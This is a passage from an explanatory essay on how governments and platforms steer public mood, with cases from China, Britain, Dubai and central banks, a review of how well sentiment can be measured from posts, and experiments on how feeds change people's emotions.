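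In 2013 and 2014 people wrote these posts by hand. Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025) reports on leaked files from another Chinese company, GoLaxy, which apparently used AI to shape opinion and suppress dissent in Hong Kong and Taiwan. According to Benson and Goldstein, GoLaxy builds profiles of social media users and then engages them through fake personas that software tailors to each user. Cowhig's *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026) describes the Chinese security ministry's own concern that cheap, human-sounding AI text from others could threaten the Party's leadership.

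### Fear in Britain, happiness in Dubai

Democracies try to move public feeling too. On 22 March 2020, the day before Britain's first Covid-19 lockdown, a group of behavioural scientists known as SPI-B sent the government a paper on how to get more people to keep their distance. They wrote that many people still did not feel "sufficiently personally threatened", perhaps because few people of their age were dying. They suggested using hard-hitting emotional messages to make complacent people feel more threatened. They said the messages should also tell people how to protect themselves, and that frightening people through the media could have bad side effects.

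In January 2021 a group of psychologists and therapists complained to the British Psychological Society that the British government had used fear unethically and without people's consent in its response to the pandemic. The society defended its members' advice as socially responsible. Simon Ruda, a co-founder of the government's "nudge unit", later called the level of fear the most far-reaching mistake of the pandemic response. Leaked messages published in 2023 showed that the health secretary, Matt Hancock, had talked in December 2020 about frightening "the pants off everyone" with news of a new variant.

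Members of SPI-B replied that their paper had set out a range of options, including appeals to people's concern for each other, and that they had advised against relying on fear. They also had a good argument that some fear was appropriate, since the virus was killing hundreds of people a day in Britain by the end of that month. Whether a message was fair depends on what it made people believe. A healthy 20-year-old who felt in little personal danger was right, and a campaign that made them feel more threatened would have made their view of the risk less accurate. But they might also have badly underestimated the danger to a grandparent, and a frightening message about that danger could have been true.

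Dubai's government measures happiness in order to raise it. Since 2014 it has asked users of public services to press a happy, neutral or unhappy face, as part of a plan to make Dubai the happiest city in the world. The buttons mostly measure satisfaction with the service, and a manager can harmlessly improve the score by shortening the queue. But the United Arab Emirates bans political parties, and under a 2021 law on rumours and cybercrime, people can go to prison for spreading news that stirs up public opinion or causes panic. People who object to that law can't use the buttons to say so.

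### Central banks and open steering

Central banks openly steer expectations. If companies and workers expect prices to rise by 5%, they will set prices and demand wages to match, which helps to produce inflation of about 5%. Convincing them that inflation will return to 2% therefore helps to bring it down. One of a central bank's tools is "forward guidance", a public statement of how it is likely to set interest rates in future. The bank publishes this self-altering forecast because it affects the outcome.

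In July 2012 investors feared that the euro would break up, and Spain was paying more than 7% to borrow for ten years. Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the currency. The bank then announced a programme for buying the bonds of governments in trouble, and by mid-September Spain's rate had fallen below 6%. The bank never bought any bonds under the programme. As with Roosevelt's broadcast, people calmed down because they believed a promise that the speaker had the means to keep.

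Opponents challenged the programme in Germany's constitutional court, which referred the case to the European Court of Justice. The European court upheld the programme in 2015. Politicians can also question central bankers in public. In 2014 a British MP, Pat McFadden, told the governor of the Bank of England that the bank was behaving like an "unreliable boyfriend" because its hints about interest rates kept changing.

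Central banks' efforts to guide inflation expectations show that a government body can openly shift a whole population's outlook, although an expectation about inflation is not a mood, and bond traders can judge what a central banker tells them better than most people can.

| Practice | Openness | Freedom to dissent | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's opinion guidance | Officials announce the policy but hide who writes the fabricated posts | Some criticism survives, but censors suppress posts that could lead to collective action | The Party leadership, which also controls the courts |
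| Britain's Covid-19 messages | Adverts carried the government's name, and the advisers' paper came out within months | Critics could publish freely, though lockdown rules restricted protests | Parliament and the courts |
| Dubai's happiness programme | The government publicises the measurement and the aim | The law punishes much criticism of the state | The ruler, since no elected parliament can overrule him |
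| Central banks in Europe | The bank publishes its statements and usually its forecasts | Anyone may attack the bank's policy | Courts, and governments that agree to change the bank's legal powers |

Oversight in Britain was weaker in practice than the table suggests, because formal powers help only if someone uses them in time. Parliament voted on the lockdown laws but not on how frightening the adverts should be. The advertising regulator did more. After complaints in early 2021, the government agreed to drop a radio advert that said people exercising in the park were "highly likely" to have the virus.

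### When a government hides bad news from itself

Supporters of the forecast-only view object that steering the public mood hides how people have reacted, and the same objection applies to a government that suppresses bad news about itself. In late December 2019 Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues about a cluster of patients with a SARS-like illness. Police reprimanded him for spreading rumours. This effort to calm the public in early January silenced one of the people who could have told the government how bad things were. Li died of Covid-19 in February, and the authorities withdrew the reprimand in March.

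The loss is greatest when the officials who remove complaints are also the ones people complain about. Suppose residents of one city post 100 complaints a day about their hospitals, and residents of another post 1,000. If officials in the first city delete half and officials in the second delete 95%, a minister in the capital sees 50 complaints from each. The minister can't tell that the second city's hospitals are worse, and officials there have learned that deleting complaints is easier than repairing hospitals.

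China's leaders know about this problem. King and colleagues argue that censors in those years tolerated much criticism because the central government could learn from it which local leaders were failing. On their account, censors concentrated on posts that might bring people onto the streets. In a 2016 speech, *在网络安全和信息化工作座谈会上的讲话*, Xi told officials to go online often to learn what people think, and to welcome well-meant criticism even when it is harsh. In his 2025 speech, he again asked officials to get better at understanding public sentiment through the internet. The government also runs complaint hotlines, commissions surveys, and can count angry posts before deleting them.

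This reply works better for protests than for pessimism. Censors can remove a call to gather in a square and leave the complaint behind it visible, but when they remove "hard work is useless", they remove the complaint itself. Counting posts before deleting them helps the government only while people keep writing them, and many will stop, or hide their feelings, once they know that officials are watching. Officials must also decide which criticism is well meant, and they judge this poorly when the criticism embarrasses them.

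Approval ratings cannot easily replace the lost signal either. The Qiushi commentary cites surveys in which over 95% of people were satisfied with internet clean-up campaigns. After the early findings on fabricated posts became public, the *Global Times*, a Party-owned newspaper, claimed in an editorial that Chinese society generally agreed on the need for opinion guidance. King and colleagues tested this claim against online comments on the editorial. Among comments that took a side, 82% on the newspaper's own site supported guidance, but only 30% did on Weibo, China's equivalent of Twitter. Neither group represents the public, and people willing to criticise the policy under their own accounts may be unusual, but the gap shows that the level of support a government finds depends heavily on where it looks.

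Democratic governments can fool themselves in this way too. A ministry that has spent months frightening people can't treat their fear as independent evidence that they want stricter rules. It is better placed than China's regulator mainly because newspapers, opposition parties and courts can bring it bad news it did not ask for.

### What a government may ask of the platform

On this view, the platform may say nothing to its users on the eve of the verdict. The only step the view nearly always requires is sending the forecast to officials, because they can't prepare for anger they don't know about. They might then publish the court's reasons early or put more staff on emergency lines. They might also arrest the organisers of a peaceful protest, in which case the platform would have helped them.

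The government should decide whether to publish the forecast. If the public is as excitable as the one described earlier, the government could reasonably keep the forecast private, since publishing it would add 8 points of anger. If it followed the central banks' example, it would publish the forecast along with its planned response.

The government may also order the platform to reorder the feed. Using this power after a verdict is awkward because the court is part of the state, and some of the anger will be directed at the state. An accountable version of the view would therefore require a law that permits such orders, immediate publication of each order, and a quick appeal to judges who had no part in the verdict. China's version has no such requirements, so officials there could have the platform demote angry posts about an unjust ruling along with false posts.

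A chatbot may send people an explanation of the ruling under the government's name. Following Chinese practice would mean going further and posting cheerful messages about something else under the names of invented citizens. The argument from panic does little to support this, since Roosevelt and Draghi both calmed people while speaking as themselves, and a parliament can't stop a campaign it doesn't know about.

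## How well collective mood can be measured and forecast

The platform has to measure anger before it can forecast it, and the oldest way to measure feeling in text is to count words.

### Counting words

Dodds, Harris and colleagues (2011), in *Temporal patterns of happiness and information in a global social network*, describe the Hedonometer, which estimates how happy Twitter is from a list of 10,222 common words. Fifty people rated each word from 1 (sad) to 9 (happy). The score of a text is the average rating of its words, weighted by how often each appears:

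h(text) = (h₁f₁ + h₂f₂ + …) / (f₁ + f₂ + …)

Here h is a word's rating and f is the number of times it occurs. The Hedonometer excludes words rated between 4 and 6, because words like "the" are very common and express no feeling. The remaining 3,686 words make up about 23% of the words in tweets.

The sentence "The reunion had laughter" scores 7.73, because the formula drops "the" (4.98) and "had" (4.74) and averages "reunion" (6.96) and "laughter" (8.50). "The reunion had no laughter" should score much lower, but the formula averages in "no" like any other word instead of using it to reverse "laughter". Even if "no" had the lowest possible rating of 1, the sentence would score 5.49, which is still on the happy side of neutral. The method also can't detect irony, so "lovely reunion" gets the same score whether the writer means it or is describing a dinner that ended in a fight.

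Dodds and colleagues accept that the Hedonometer is unreliable for single sentences. They built it to score millions of tweets at a time, so that errors in individual sentences can cancel out. But the errors don't cancel when everyone is writing about the same thing. On 24 May 2010 the score fell partly because people were discussing the last episode of the TV series *Lost*, and the word "lost" has a low rating of 2.76. The lowest day in the first three years of data was the day people learned of Osama bin Laden's death. On the Hedonometer website, the team explains the low score by people's very negative view of bin Laden and the very negative way he died, although many people celebrated the news.

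A verdict would cause the same problem, because posts about a murder trial contain "murder", "victim" and "prison" no matter how their writers feel. An anger index built from a word list could therefore jump after a ruling that almost everyone welcomed.

### Training a model on labels or surveys

Some programs add rules to a word list. Metzler, Pellert and Garcia (2022), in *Using Social Media Data to Capture Emotions Before and During COVID-19*, describe two that recognise phrases such as "not happy" and give extra weight to "very". For more recent systems, people label thousands of posts by emotion, and a neural network learns to predict the labels from the words, their order and their context. Anyone can look up how a word list such as the Hedonometer's rates "lost". A neural network handles negation better, but its systematic errors are harder to find because nobody can easily tell why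 it labelled a particular post angry.

Researchers can also train a model directly on surveys. They give it the words people use in many places and how satisfied people there say they are, and it learns which words go with satisfaction. They then test it on places left out of the training data.

*Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) compared these methods across 1,208 US counties, using more than a billion tweets and 1.73 million answers to a Gallup survey. Counties whose tweets used more happy words reported lower life satisfaction, on average. The correlation with life satisfaction was −0.27 for the Hedonometer's word list and −0.21 for the positive words in LIWC, a widely used set of word lists compiled by psychologists. Correlations run from −1 (one measure falls as the other rises) through 0 (no relationship) to 1 (the two move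 together perfectly).

A few common words caused much of the error. "Lol", "love" and "good" made up about a quarter of all the positive words LIWC counted, and people used them more in less happy counties, many of them in the South. "Frustrating" and "weird" were more common in happier counties, probably because older and better-educated people use them more. Removing three words from LIWC's positive list changed its correlation with reported happiness from −0.13 to 0.13. Models that Jaidka and colleagues trained on the survey itself reached correlations of 0.51 to 0.64.

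Better sampling has also helped. Early studies pooled all the tweets from a county. Later ones averaged each person's tweets first, then gave more weight to groups that were underrepresented on Twitter by age, gender, income and education. Kjell and colleagues report that, with these changes, the correlation between Twitter-based estimates and another survey of life satisfaction in US counties rose from 0.37 to 0.54. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation in the survey results that the Twitter estimates accounted for, which rose from 14% to 29%.

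It is less clear what the trained models detect. When Jaidka and colleagues controlled for income and education, most of the links between language and well-being shrank considerably. A model may therefore score well largely by recognising how people in richer counties write. That may be enough to map well-being, but a county's wealth hardly changes from one day to the next, so recognising it doesn't help show whether people there are angrier today than yesterday.

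### Comparing a place with itself

Tracking one place over time avoids some of these errors. Suppose people in one town use "love" in 10% of their posts, while people in a happier town use it in 6%, because their writing habits differ. A word count would wrongly rank the first town as happier. If good news then raises the figures to 11% and 7%, the count correctly shows that mood has improved in both towns, because those habits haven't changed.

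This fails when writing habits change too, as they do every 1 January, when people write "Happy New Year". It also works poorly for things that barely change. In an early Facebook study that Kjell and colleagues describe, users' life satisfaction was higher in months when they used more negative words, with a correlation of 0.72. Moods change faster and more widely than life satisfaction, and Metzler and colleagues found that text tracked moods best when they varied a lot, as at the start of the pandemic.

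The most impressive result comes from Austria, where the newspaper Der Standard spent 20 days in November 2020 asking visitors to its website how they had felt the day before. *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions* (Pellert, Metzler and colleagues, 2021) compared 268,128 answers with 452,013 posts from the newspaper's forum, scored with both a word list and a neural network. The correlation between the two daily series was 0.93, and changes in the text accounted for 70% of the variation in day-to-day changes in reported mood. Readers could answer the survey without having posted, so the posts seem to have reflected the mood of silent readers too.

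Still, the comparison rests on only 20 daily data points, all from a tense month of rising infections. One of the negative measures, LIWC's list of German negative words, also failed. Its correlation with mood on the forum was just 0.03, possibly because the list lacks the dialect words Austrians use to complain and swear, which is a concern for anyone trying to measure anger.

When Pellert and colleagues used Austrian tweets instead of forum posts, the correlation with the survey fell to 0.63. They then noticed that the tweets seemed to lag the survey by a day, and shifting the Twitter data by a day raised the correlation to 0.90. They hadn't planned this second test, so it is weaker evidence. If the lag is real, though, an index built from Twitter measures the previous day's mood.

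Garcia, Pellert and colleagues ran a longer test in *Social media emotion macroscopes reflect emotional experiences in society at large* (2021), comparing 1.5 billion British tweets with a weekly YouGov survey of about 2,000 people, designed to represent the country. Before starting, they published their hypotheses and said they would test them twice, on data up to October 2020 and on data from the following eight months, which hadn't happened yet.

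| Reported emotion | Method | Correlation to October 2020 | Correlation over the next eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sad | Word list | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Sad | Neural network | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Scared | Word list | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Scared | Neural network | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Happy | Word list | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Happy | Neural network | 0.58 | 0.55 |

The results for sadness remained good. The results for fear at first looked better than they were because fear spiked enormously when the pandemic began, and they weakened once the spike had passed. The list of positive words was nearly useless, perhaps because people use kind words to comfort each other in bad times.

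A correlation of 0.67 is useful but leaves a lot of uncertainty. If sadness on Twitter is two standard deviations above its usual level one week, the best guess is that reported sadness is about 1.3 standard deviations above its usual level. Surveys don't match each other perfectly either. Garcia and colleagues found that weekly American polls taken at the same time correlated at 0.66 on support for Joe Biden and 0.53 on support for Donald Trump.

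Tweets containing sad words were also 75% more likely than others to refer to a third person. Some users may have been describing how people around them felt, which would help explain how tweets could track the mood of a country where most people don't use Twitter. This also means an anger index can rise because people are tweeting about other people's anger.

None of these studies compared expressed anger with people's own reports of anger. Garcia and colleagues came closest. In a further analysis, they found a correlation of 0.5 to 0.7 between tweets that explicitly mentioned being frustrated and reported frustration. The platform would have to run its own survey to find out whether an index of 44 means people feel angrier.

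### Language models as readers and as respondents

A large language model can score a post without special training. In *Nowcasting the euro area with social media data*, Boss, Longo and Onorante (2025) used one to classify whether Reddit posts suggested that inflation or unemployment would rise, fall or do neither. They labelled 677 posts by hand to check its answers. On a standard measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.71 for inflation and 0.75 for unemployment, while two word lists scored between 0.29 and 0.34. Adding the model's readings improved estimates of current inflation and unemployment. A model that can interpret an argument about inflation should also be able to interpret a negated phrase such as "no laughter", although anger is harder to label than a prediction about prices.

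Some researchers ask a language model to answer survey questions about mood. *Extracting Affect Aggregates from Longitudinal Social Media Data with Temporal Adapters* (2024) describes how a model adapted to British tweets answers YouGov's mood question. Other researchers use no new posts and rely on what the model learned in training.

Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, tested two ways of using GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to estimate how groups of Americans answer survey questions. They used 84 political questions from a 2022 survey of about 60,000 Americans, whom they divided into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology. In one method, the model answered each question 20 times as a member of a group. In the other, it directly estimated what share of the group would choose each answer. The direct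 estimate was closer to the real survey in 77% of cases. The simulated individuals' answers were far too alike, and often all 20 were the same. The direct estimates were less accurate for conservatives, and the model's training data may have included summaries of the survey.

This sameness would be a serious fault in a mood forecast. With the spread of anger assumed earlier, about 2.3 million of the platform's 100 million users are very angry. A simulation that got the average right but halved the spread would produce only about 3,000.

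Models can also predict what people think about each other. In a worldwide survey, 69% of people said they would give 1% of their income to fight climate change, but people guessed on average that only 43% would. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) tested how well four models could predict these guesses in 125 countries. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, was off by about 5 percentage points, and its estimates of the gap between actual and guessed willingness had a correlation of 0.77 with the real gaps. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation was only 0.15. All four models did worse in poorer and less connected countries. Claude was about as accurate as an ordinary statistical regression, and did best when it was told how willing people in each country were to give, which has to be measured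 by survey first.

Predicting how the public will react to a particular piece of news comes closest to what the platform needs. *From Individuals to Crowds* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reads a Weibo user's old posts, describes the user's interests and temperament, and writes the comment that user might make about a news story. It was tested on three stories, about tourists poisoned by a hotpot, a ban on recruiting only from top universities, and a job scam. The system chose the right emotion out of seven for 36%, 44% and 48% of users. An untrained model was right for 12%, 8% and 38%, and tended to write upbeat comments that real users would not have made.

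A system can misjudge individuals and still be right about the group if its errors cancel out. Training brought the predicted mix of emotions closer to the real one for all three stories, but three are too few to show how well the system would do on others.

Companies have since replaced the models in these studies with much more capable ones, which may well imitate people better. But a model that relies only on its training data has no information about what made people angry last week, however well it reasons.

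### From nowcast to forecast

Most of this evidence is about nowcasts, or estimates of current mood. A platform could make excellent nowcasts and still be unable to forecast tomorrow's mood. Pellert and colleagues compared posts with moods from the same days or a day apart. Garcia and colleagues predicted that their method would keep working, not how sad people would be the following week.

On the eve of the verdict, the court's decision is itself uncertain. Suppose the platform estimates a 60% chance of an acquittal, which would take the index to 50, and a 40% chance of a conviction, which would take it to 35. The weighted average is 44, but neither verdict would produce that number. The platform would do better to publish both 50 and 35, so that officials could prepare an explanation for each outcome.

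*Twitter mood predicts the stock market*, a 2011 paper by Johan Bollen, Huina Mao and Xiao-Jun Zeng, linked calmness in nearly 10 million tweets from 2008 to the Dow Jones index a few days later. Its best model predicted whether the index would rise or fall with 87% accuracy, but the test covered only 15 trading days, so the model was right on 13 of them. The researchers had also tested seven measures of mood at seven different delays. With 49 combinations and the usual 5% threshold, two or three would look significant by chance.

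A London hedge fund that traded on Twitter sentiment opened that year and closed after about a month. In 2017 Michael Lachanski and Steven Pav rebuilt the measure and could not confirm that it predicted share prices.

According to Kjell and colleagues, interest in this kind of tracking faded after the failure of Google Flu Trends, which used searches to estimate flu cases up to a week before official figures appeared. In 2013 its estimates were nearly double the official ones. It couldn't distinguish people who had flu from people who were worried about it. An anger index could fail in the same way if news reports about public anger led people to write about anger.

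### A good alarm that is usually wrong

Rare events are hard to forecast, as Lansdall-Welfare and colleagues found with the British riots of 2011. This is true even for a system that rarely makes mistakes.

Suppose the platform's anger index surges on 10 days out of 1,000. Its alarm catches 9 of the 10 surges and goes off on only 5% of the other 990 days.

| | Surge | No surge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
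| Alarm | 9 | 49.5 | 58.5 |
| No alarm | 1 | 940.5 | 941.5 |

Of about 59 alarms, only 9, or 15%, are real. The system is right on 95% of days, but a system that never raised the alarm would be right on 99%. Cutting false alarms from 5% of ordinary days to 1% would help a great deal, but slightly more than half of all alarms would still be false.

If only 15% of such alarms are real, acting on them is worthwhile only when the benefit of acting on a real surge is at least 6.5 times the downside of acting once. Keeping a few extra moderators on call could easily meet that threshold. Reordering everyone's feed probably wouldn't, since the platform would be demoting angry posts on about 50 ordinary days to catch 9 surges. The case for acting is weaker still if the only aim is to prevent violence. If one surge in ten led to violence, only about one alarm in 65 would precede it.

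The same alarm is much more likely to be right on the eve of a divisive verdict. Suppose half of all such verdicts cause a surge, so anyone who knows the date can already put the chance at one in two. Out of 100 verdicts, the alarm would catch 45 of the 50 surges and go off wrongly 2 or 3 times, so about 95% of its alarms would be real. This assumes that the alarm uses more than the court's timetable, such as what people are writing about the case.

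The platform would also find it hard to learn how good its alarm is. If it caught 9 out of 10 surges, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. Once it starts acting on its alarms, it can no longer be sure which were false.

### Whose mood is in the data

People who post are not a random sample of the public, and some post far more than others. Suppose 90 users write one post each, with an anger score of 30, and 10 users write 20 posts each, with a score of 80. The average post scores 64, but if we average each person's posts first, the average person scores 35. The second figure is clearly better for a platform that wants to know how people feel.

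Weighting can correct some of the remaining imbalance. In Garcia and colleagues' sample, men wrote 64% of the tweets whose author's gender was known, so the researchers calculated each emotion separately for men and women and averaged the two. But this works only if the women who post feel much like the women who don't, and weighting can't represent a group that is missing altogether.

Kjell and colleagues cite estimates that 8% to 18% of Twitter accounts are bots. Averaging by person ensures that an account posting a thousand times a day counts only once, but it doesn't reduce the influence of a thousand accounts that each post once a day. Language models have made it easy to give each of those accounts its own voice. Kjell and colleagues wrote in 2023 that software could detect bots accurately, but they worried that better language models would make this harder.

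AI also changes what real people post. Someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up a furious complaint may publish a polite one, and the index would record less anger than the writer felt. If more people do this every year, measured anger will fall even if people are just as angry as before.

Changes a platform makes to its systems can also look like changes in mood. Kjell and colleagues describe sudden jumps in word frequencies on Twitter caused by undocumented changes in how the company processed tweets. Outside researchers may not know about such changes, though a company measuring its own users would.

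### Writing for an audience that keeps score

People may also write differently once they know someone is measuring their mood. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Stop the Chill* (2026) argues that people who think they are under surveillance may be less willing to publish critical opinions. The advocacy group wants Congress to stop federally funded police forces from using AI to analyse the sentiment of whole populations. It points out that in 2025 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement sought contractors to monitor whether social media posts were positive, neutral or negative.

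Some evidence suggests that surveillance changes behaviour. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism fell sharply after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance. Penney's finding concerns what people read, and they may be even more cautious about what they publish under their own names.

Even a modest effect could distort the index. Suppose 10% of users have an anger score of 90 and the rest have 30, so the average is 36. If half of the angry users stop posting, the index falls to about 33. A platform that had just reordered its feed might wrongly conclude that the change had made users less angry.

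Publishing forecasts, as supporters of the forecast-only view want the platform to do, can make users more likely to hide their feelings, because each forecast reminds them that the platform is reading their posts for signs of anger. People may mind less if they trust that nobody will trace the figures back to them, and they have less reason to hide their feelings from a company that only publishes an average than from the police.

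The platform could check for this by asking people how they feel. If anger has a standard deviation of 20 points, an anonymous survey of 2,000 randomly chosen users would estimate the average to within about a point, provided that those who answered were typical of all users. If the index fell while the survey average stayed level, the platform would know that people were expressing less anger but still felt as angry as before.

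## How much feeds and chatbots move people's mood

In January 2012 Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people for a week to test whether their friends' emotions would affect their own. The experiment is still the best-known attempt to shift mood through a feed, although the company never asked those people how they felt.

### Withholding emotional posts

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports an experiment that reduced the emotional posts in users' feeds. Emotional contagion is the spread of an emotion to people exposed to someone else's expression of it. The researchers called a post positive or negative if it contained at least one word from the matching LIWC list. One group saw fewer of their friends' positive posts, and another saw fewer negative ones. Each time a user loaded the feed, the software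 omitted each post of the targeted kind with a probability of between 10% and 90%, depending on the user. Positive posts were about twice as common as negative ones, so each group had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random.

When people saw fewer positive posts, positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points as a share of everything they wrote, and negative words rose by 0.04 points. When they saw fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. These effects range from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations. The average participant wrote about 200 words that week, so the largest effect amounts to one fewer positive word every five weeks.

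Kramer and colleagues concluded that friends' emotions "influence our own moods", but they had measured only words. A user who sees fewer jokes and holiday photos may post fewer of them without feeling any sadder. The researchers argued that people weren't simply copying each other, because seeing fewer negative posts also led them to write more positive words, but fitting in with the general tone would produce that result too. LIWC's word lists are also unreliable, as the comparison of US counties showed.

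The experiment is better evidence about the emotions people express than about the emotions they feel. It shows that a feed can change what people write, which matters to a platform that builds its anger index from posts. Facebook relied on its general terms of use for permission. The journal's editor, Verma, called this a matter of concern in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*.

### Rain in one city and gloom in another

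It is hard to tell without an experiment whether emotions spread between friends. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, followed a random sample of Twitter users for a week without changing what they saw. People tended to post negative tweets after seeing more negative tweets than usual, and positive ones after seeing more positive ones. The researchers tried to allow for coincidence, but two fans of the same football team will both write gloomy posts after a defeat even if neither reads the other's.

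Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, used rain to test whether moods spread between friends on Facebook. Rain in New York can affect the mood of New Yorkers, but it can't directly affect their friends in Los Angeles, where it is dry. If those friends write gloomier posts when it rains in New York, the New Yorkers' posts have probably affected their mood. The researchers compared weather records with Facebook posts from the 100 largest US cities over 1,180 days between 2009 and 2012.

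A rainy day cut the number of positive posts in a city by 1.19% and raised the number of negative ones by 1.16%. Each extra negative post led to about 1.29 more negative posts by friends, and each extra positive post to about 1.75 more positive ones. By this estimate, a rainy day in New York produced about 1,500 extra negative posts there and 700 elsewhere. The results held when the researchers allowed for posts about the weather. As a check, they tested future rain, which showed no apparent effect on friends' posts today.

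Either the effect weakens as it spreads, or the estimate of 1.29 is too high. If each gloomy post led to 1.29 more, and each of those to another 1.29, a single wet afternoon would make gloomy posts multiply without end. Coviello and colleagues also counted words, so the friends in Los Angeles may have been writing sympathetically while feeling fine.

### Hostile posts on X

More recent trials have asked people how they feel. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) describes a trial in which 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as dislike of the other party's supporters and support for political violence. The researchers counted a post as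 hostile if it expressed at least four of them.

After three days without changes, the extension altered some participants' feeds for seven days. In one experiment it pushed hostile posts far down the feed. In the other it added hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds. Participants rated their emotions from 0 to 100 in short surveys that appeared between posts.

People who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger 5.05 points lower than the control group and their sadness 3.68 lower. Those who saw more rated their anger 5.13 points higher and their sadness 4.38 higher. Neither change affected how calm or excited people felt. About 11 added posts a day were enough to raise anger by this much, and half the participants got fewer than six.

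This is good evidence that a feed can change how people feel, at least briefly. The survey appeared just after the place where a hostile post was, or would have been, so it mostly measured immediate reactions. The day after the experiment ended, the researchers asked participants how often they had felt each emotion on social media over the past week, and found no significant differences. The effects had probably faded, though a five-step scale from "never" to "all the time" could also miss a small change.

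The participants were also unusual. The researchers chose people whose feeds contained political posts and ran the trial in the summer before a presidential election. Hostile posts made up about a tenth of their feeds, and someone who follows gardeners would have seen far fewer. On the night of a divisive verdict, though, many more feeds would look like those in the trial. If reordering them lowered the invented platform's index by the same 5 points, it would reach 39 instead of 44, which would undo about a third of the expected rise. If users' words changed as little as in the Facebook experiment, the index would fall by 0.4 points at most.

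X's ordinary ranking seems to have the opposite effect. In the Cornell and Berkeley study, 806 people rated the first ten tweets from Twitter's engagement-based feed and the first ten from a chronological one. Tweets from the engagement-based feed made them angrier, by 0.27 SD overall and 0.37 SD for political tweets, but also slightly happier, by 0.12 SD. These were again reactions to one tweet at a time, so they don't show how the feed affected people's mood over the day.

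### Six months of bridging feeds

In one version of bridging-based ranking, a language model rates, from 1 to 5, how valuable an average Democrat and an average Republican would find each post. The post's score is the lower of the two ratings. Suppose the model gives a furious post about a court verdict a 5 for one party and a 2 for the other, and gives a post explaining the verdict a 3 and a 4. Both average 3.5, but the furious post scores 2 and the explanation scores 3, so the explanation ranks higher.

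Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested this version and four other algorithms on Facebook, X and Reddit. They randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to one of the five algorithms or to a control group, starting in September and October 2024, and surveyed them before the presidential election and again in January 2025. The main outcome was affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. The table gives the effects in standard deviations (SD), and an asterisk marks those that were statistically significant. A negative number means that polarization improved, but that the other two measures got worse.

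| Algorithm | Polarization | Experiences on the platforms | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote posts with bridging qualities, such as compassion and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 |
| Do the same and demote insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | 0.003 |
| Replace political posts with ones both parties would value | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 |
| Replace political posts with ones that defy stereotypes of each party | −0.020 | −0.064* | 0.013 |
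| Add news from reliable and politically varied sources | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.016 |
| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.003 |

Polarization fell slightly, and participants reported slightly worse experiences, such as seeing something that affected them negatively or making fewer meaningful connections. Most of this worsening came from two algorithms, one that added news and one that defied stereotypes. News is often grim, and both algorithms filled feeds with posts from accounts that people hadn't chosen to follow.

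The trial found no effect on well-being, which the researchers measured by asking how often people had felt cheerful, calm and rested over the previous two weeks. The result makes an average improvement of more than about 0.035 standard deviations unlikely. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, not phones, and participants spent an average of only about eight and a half minutes a day on the three platforms on desktop. So we can't infer from this result what would happen if a company changed every feed on every device.

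Stray and colleagues also asked people, while they were scrolling, whether the platform was making them feel angry, sad or disgusted that day. They found no significant effect. But they received only 2,297 answers over several months, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a reaction like the one Piccardi and colleagues found.

Some evidence therefore suggests that bridging reduces hostility between parties, but very little suggests that it improves mood. The version that clearly reduced polarization also subtracts points from posts that express moral outrage. After an unjust verdict, it would demote an accurate post by someone justifiably furious, which is the harm Srinivasan warns about.

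### Leaving Facebook or Instagram

A more drastic test is to take the feed away. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test, run before the 2020 US election. The researchers paid about a quarter of participants $150 to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks. The rest got $25 to leave for only the first week, so that everyone experienced deactivating an account. After the election, the researchers asked participants how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

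People who left Facebook for six weeks reported an emotional state 0.060 standard deviations (SD) better than people who left for one week. For Instagram, the improvement was 0.041 SD. Averaged across the two platforms and three emotions, the effect is about as large as if 3.8% of people said they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

The second figure, for Instagram, is in dispute. Its p-value of 0.016 passes the usual test of significance on its own, but not after the correction the researchers had planned in advance. The correction was needed because the wider project measured 61 outcomes, and about three of those would look significant by chance even if leaving had no effect on anything. The Facebook result still passed easily after the correction. The Instagram estimate may well be right, since it points the same way as the Facebook one, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

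Nicastro (2025), in *No, That Viral Study Doesn't Show You Can Improve Your Mental Health*, reports a broader objection from the psychologist Christopher Ferguson, who would treat any effect below 0.21 SD as indistinguishable from noise. He also thinks people begin to notice an effect only at about 0.41 SD. That is plausible, and probably few people who left Facebook noticed a difference they could put down to leaving. But treating every effect below 0.21 SD as noise goes too far, because random noise shrinks as a sample grows. With 17,802 people completing the Facebook study, chance is an unlikely explanation for its 0.060 SD effect. A large sample doesn't remove bias, though, and because participants knew they had left, some may have reported feeling better because they expected to.

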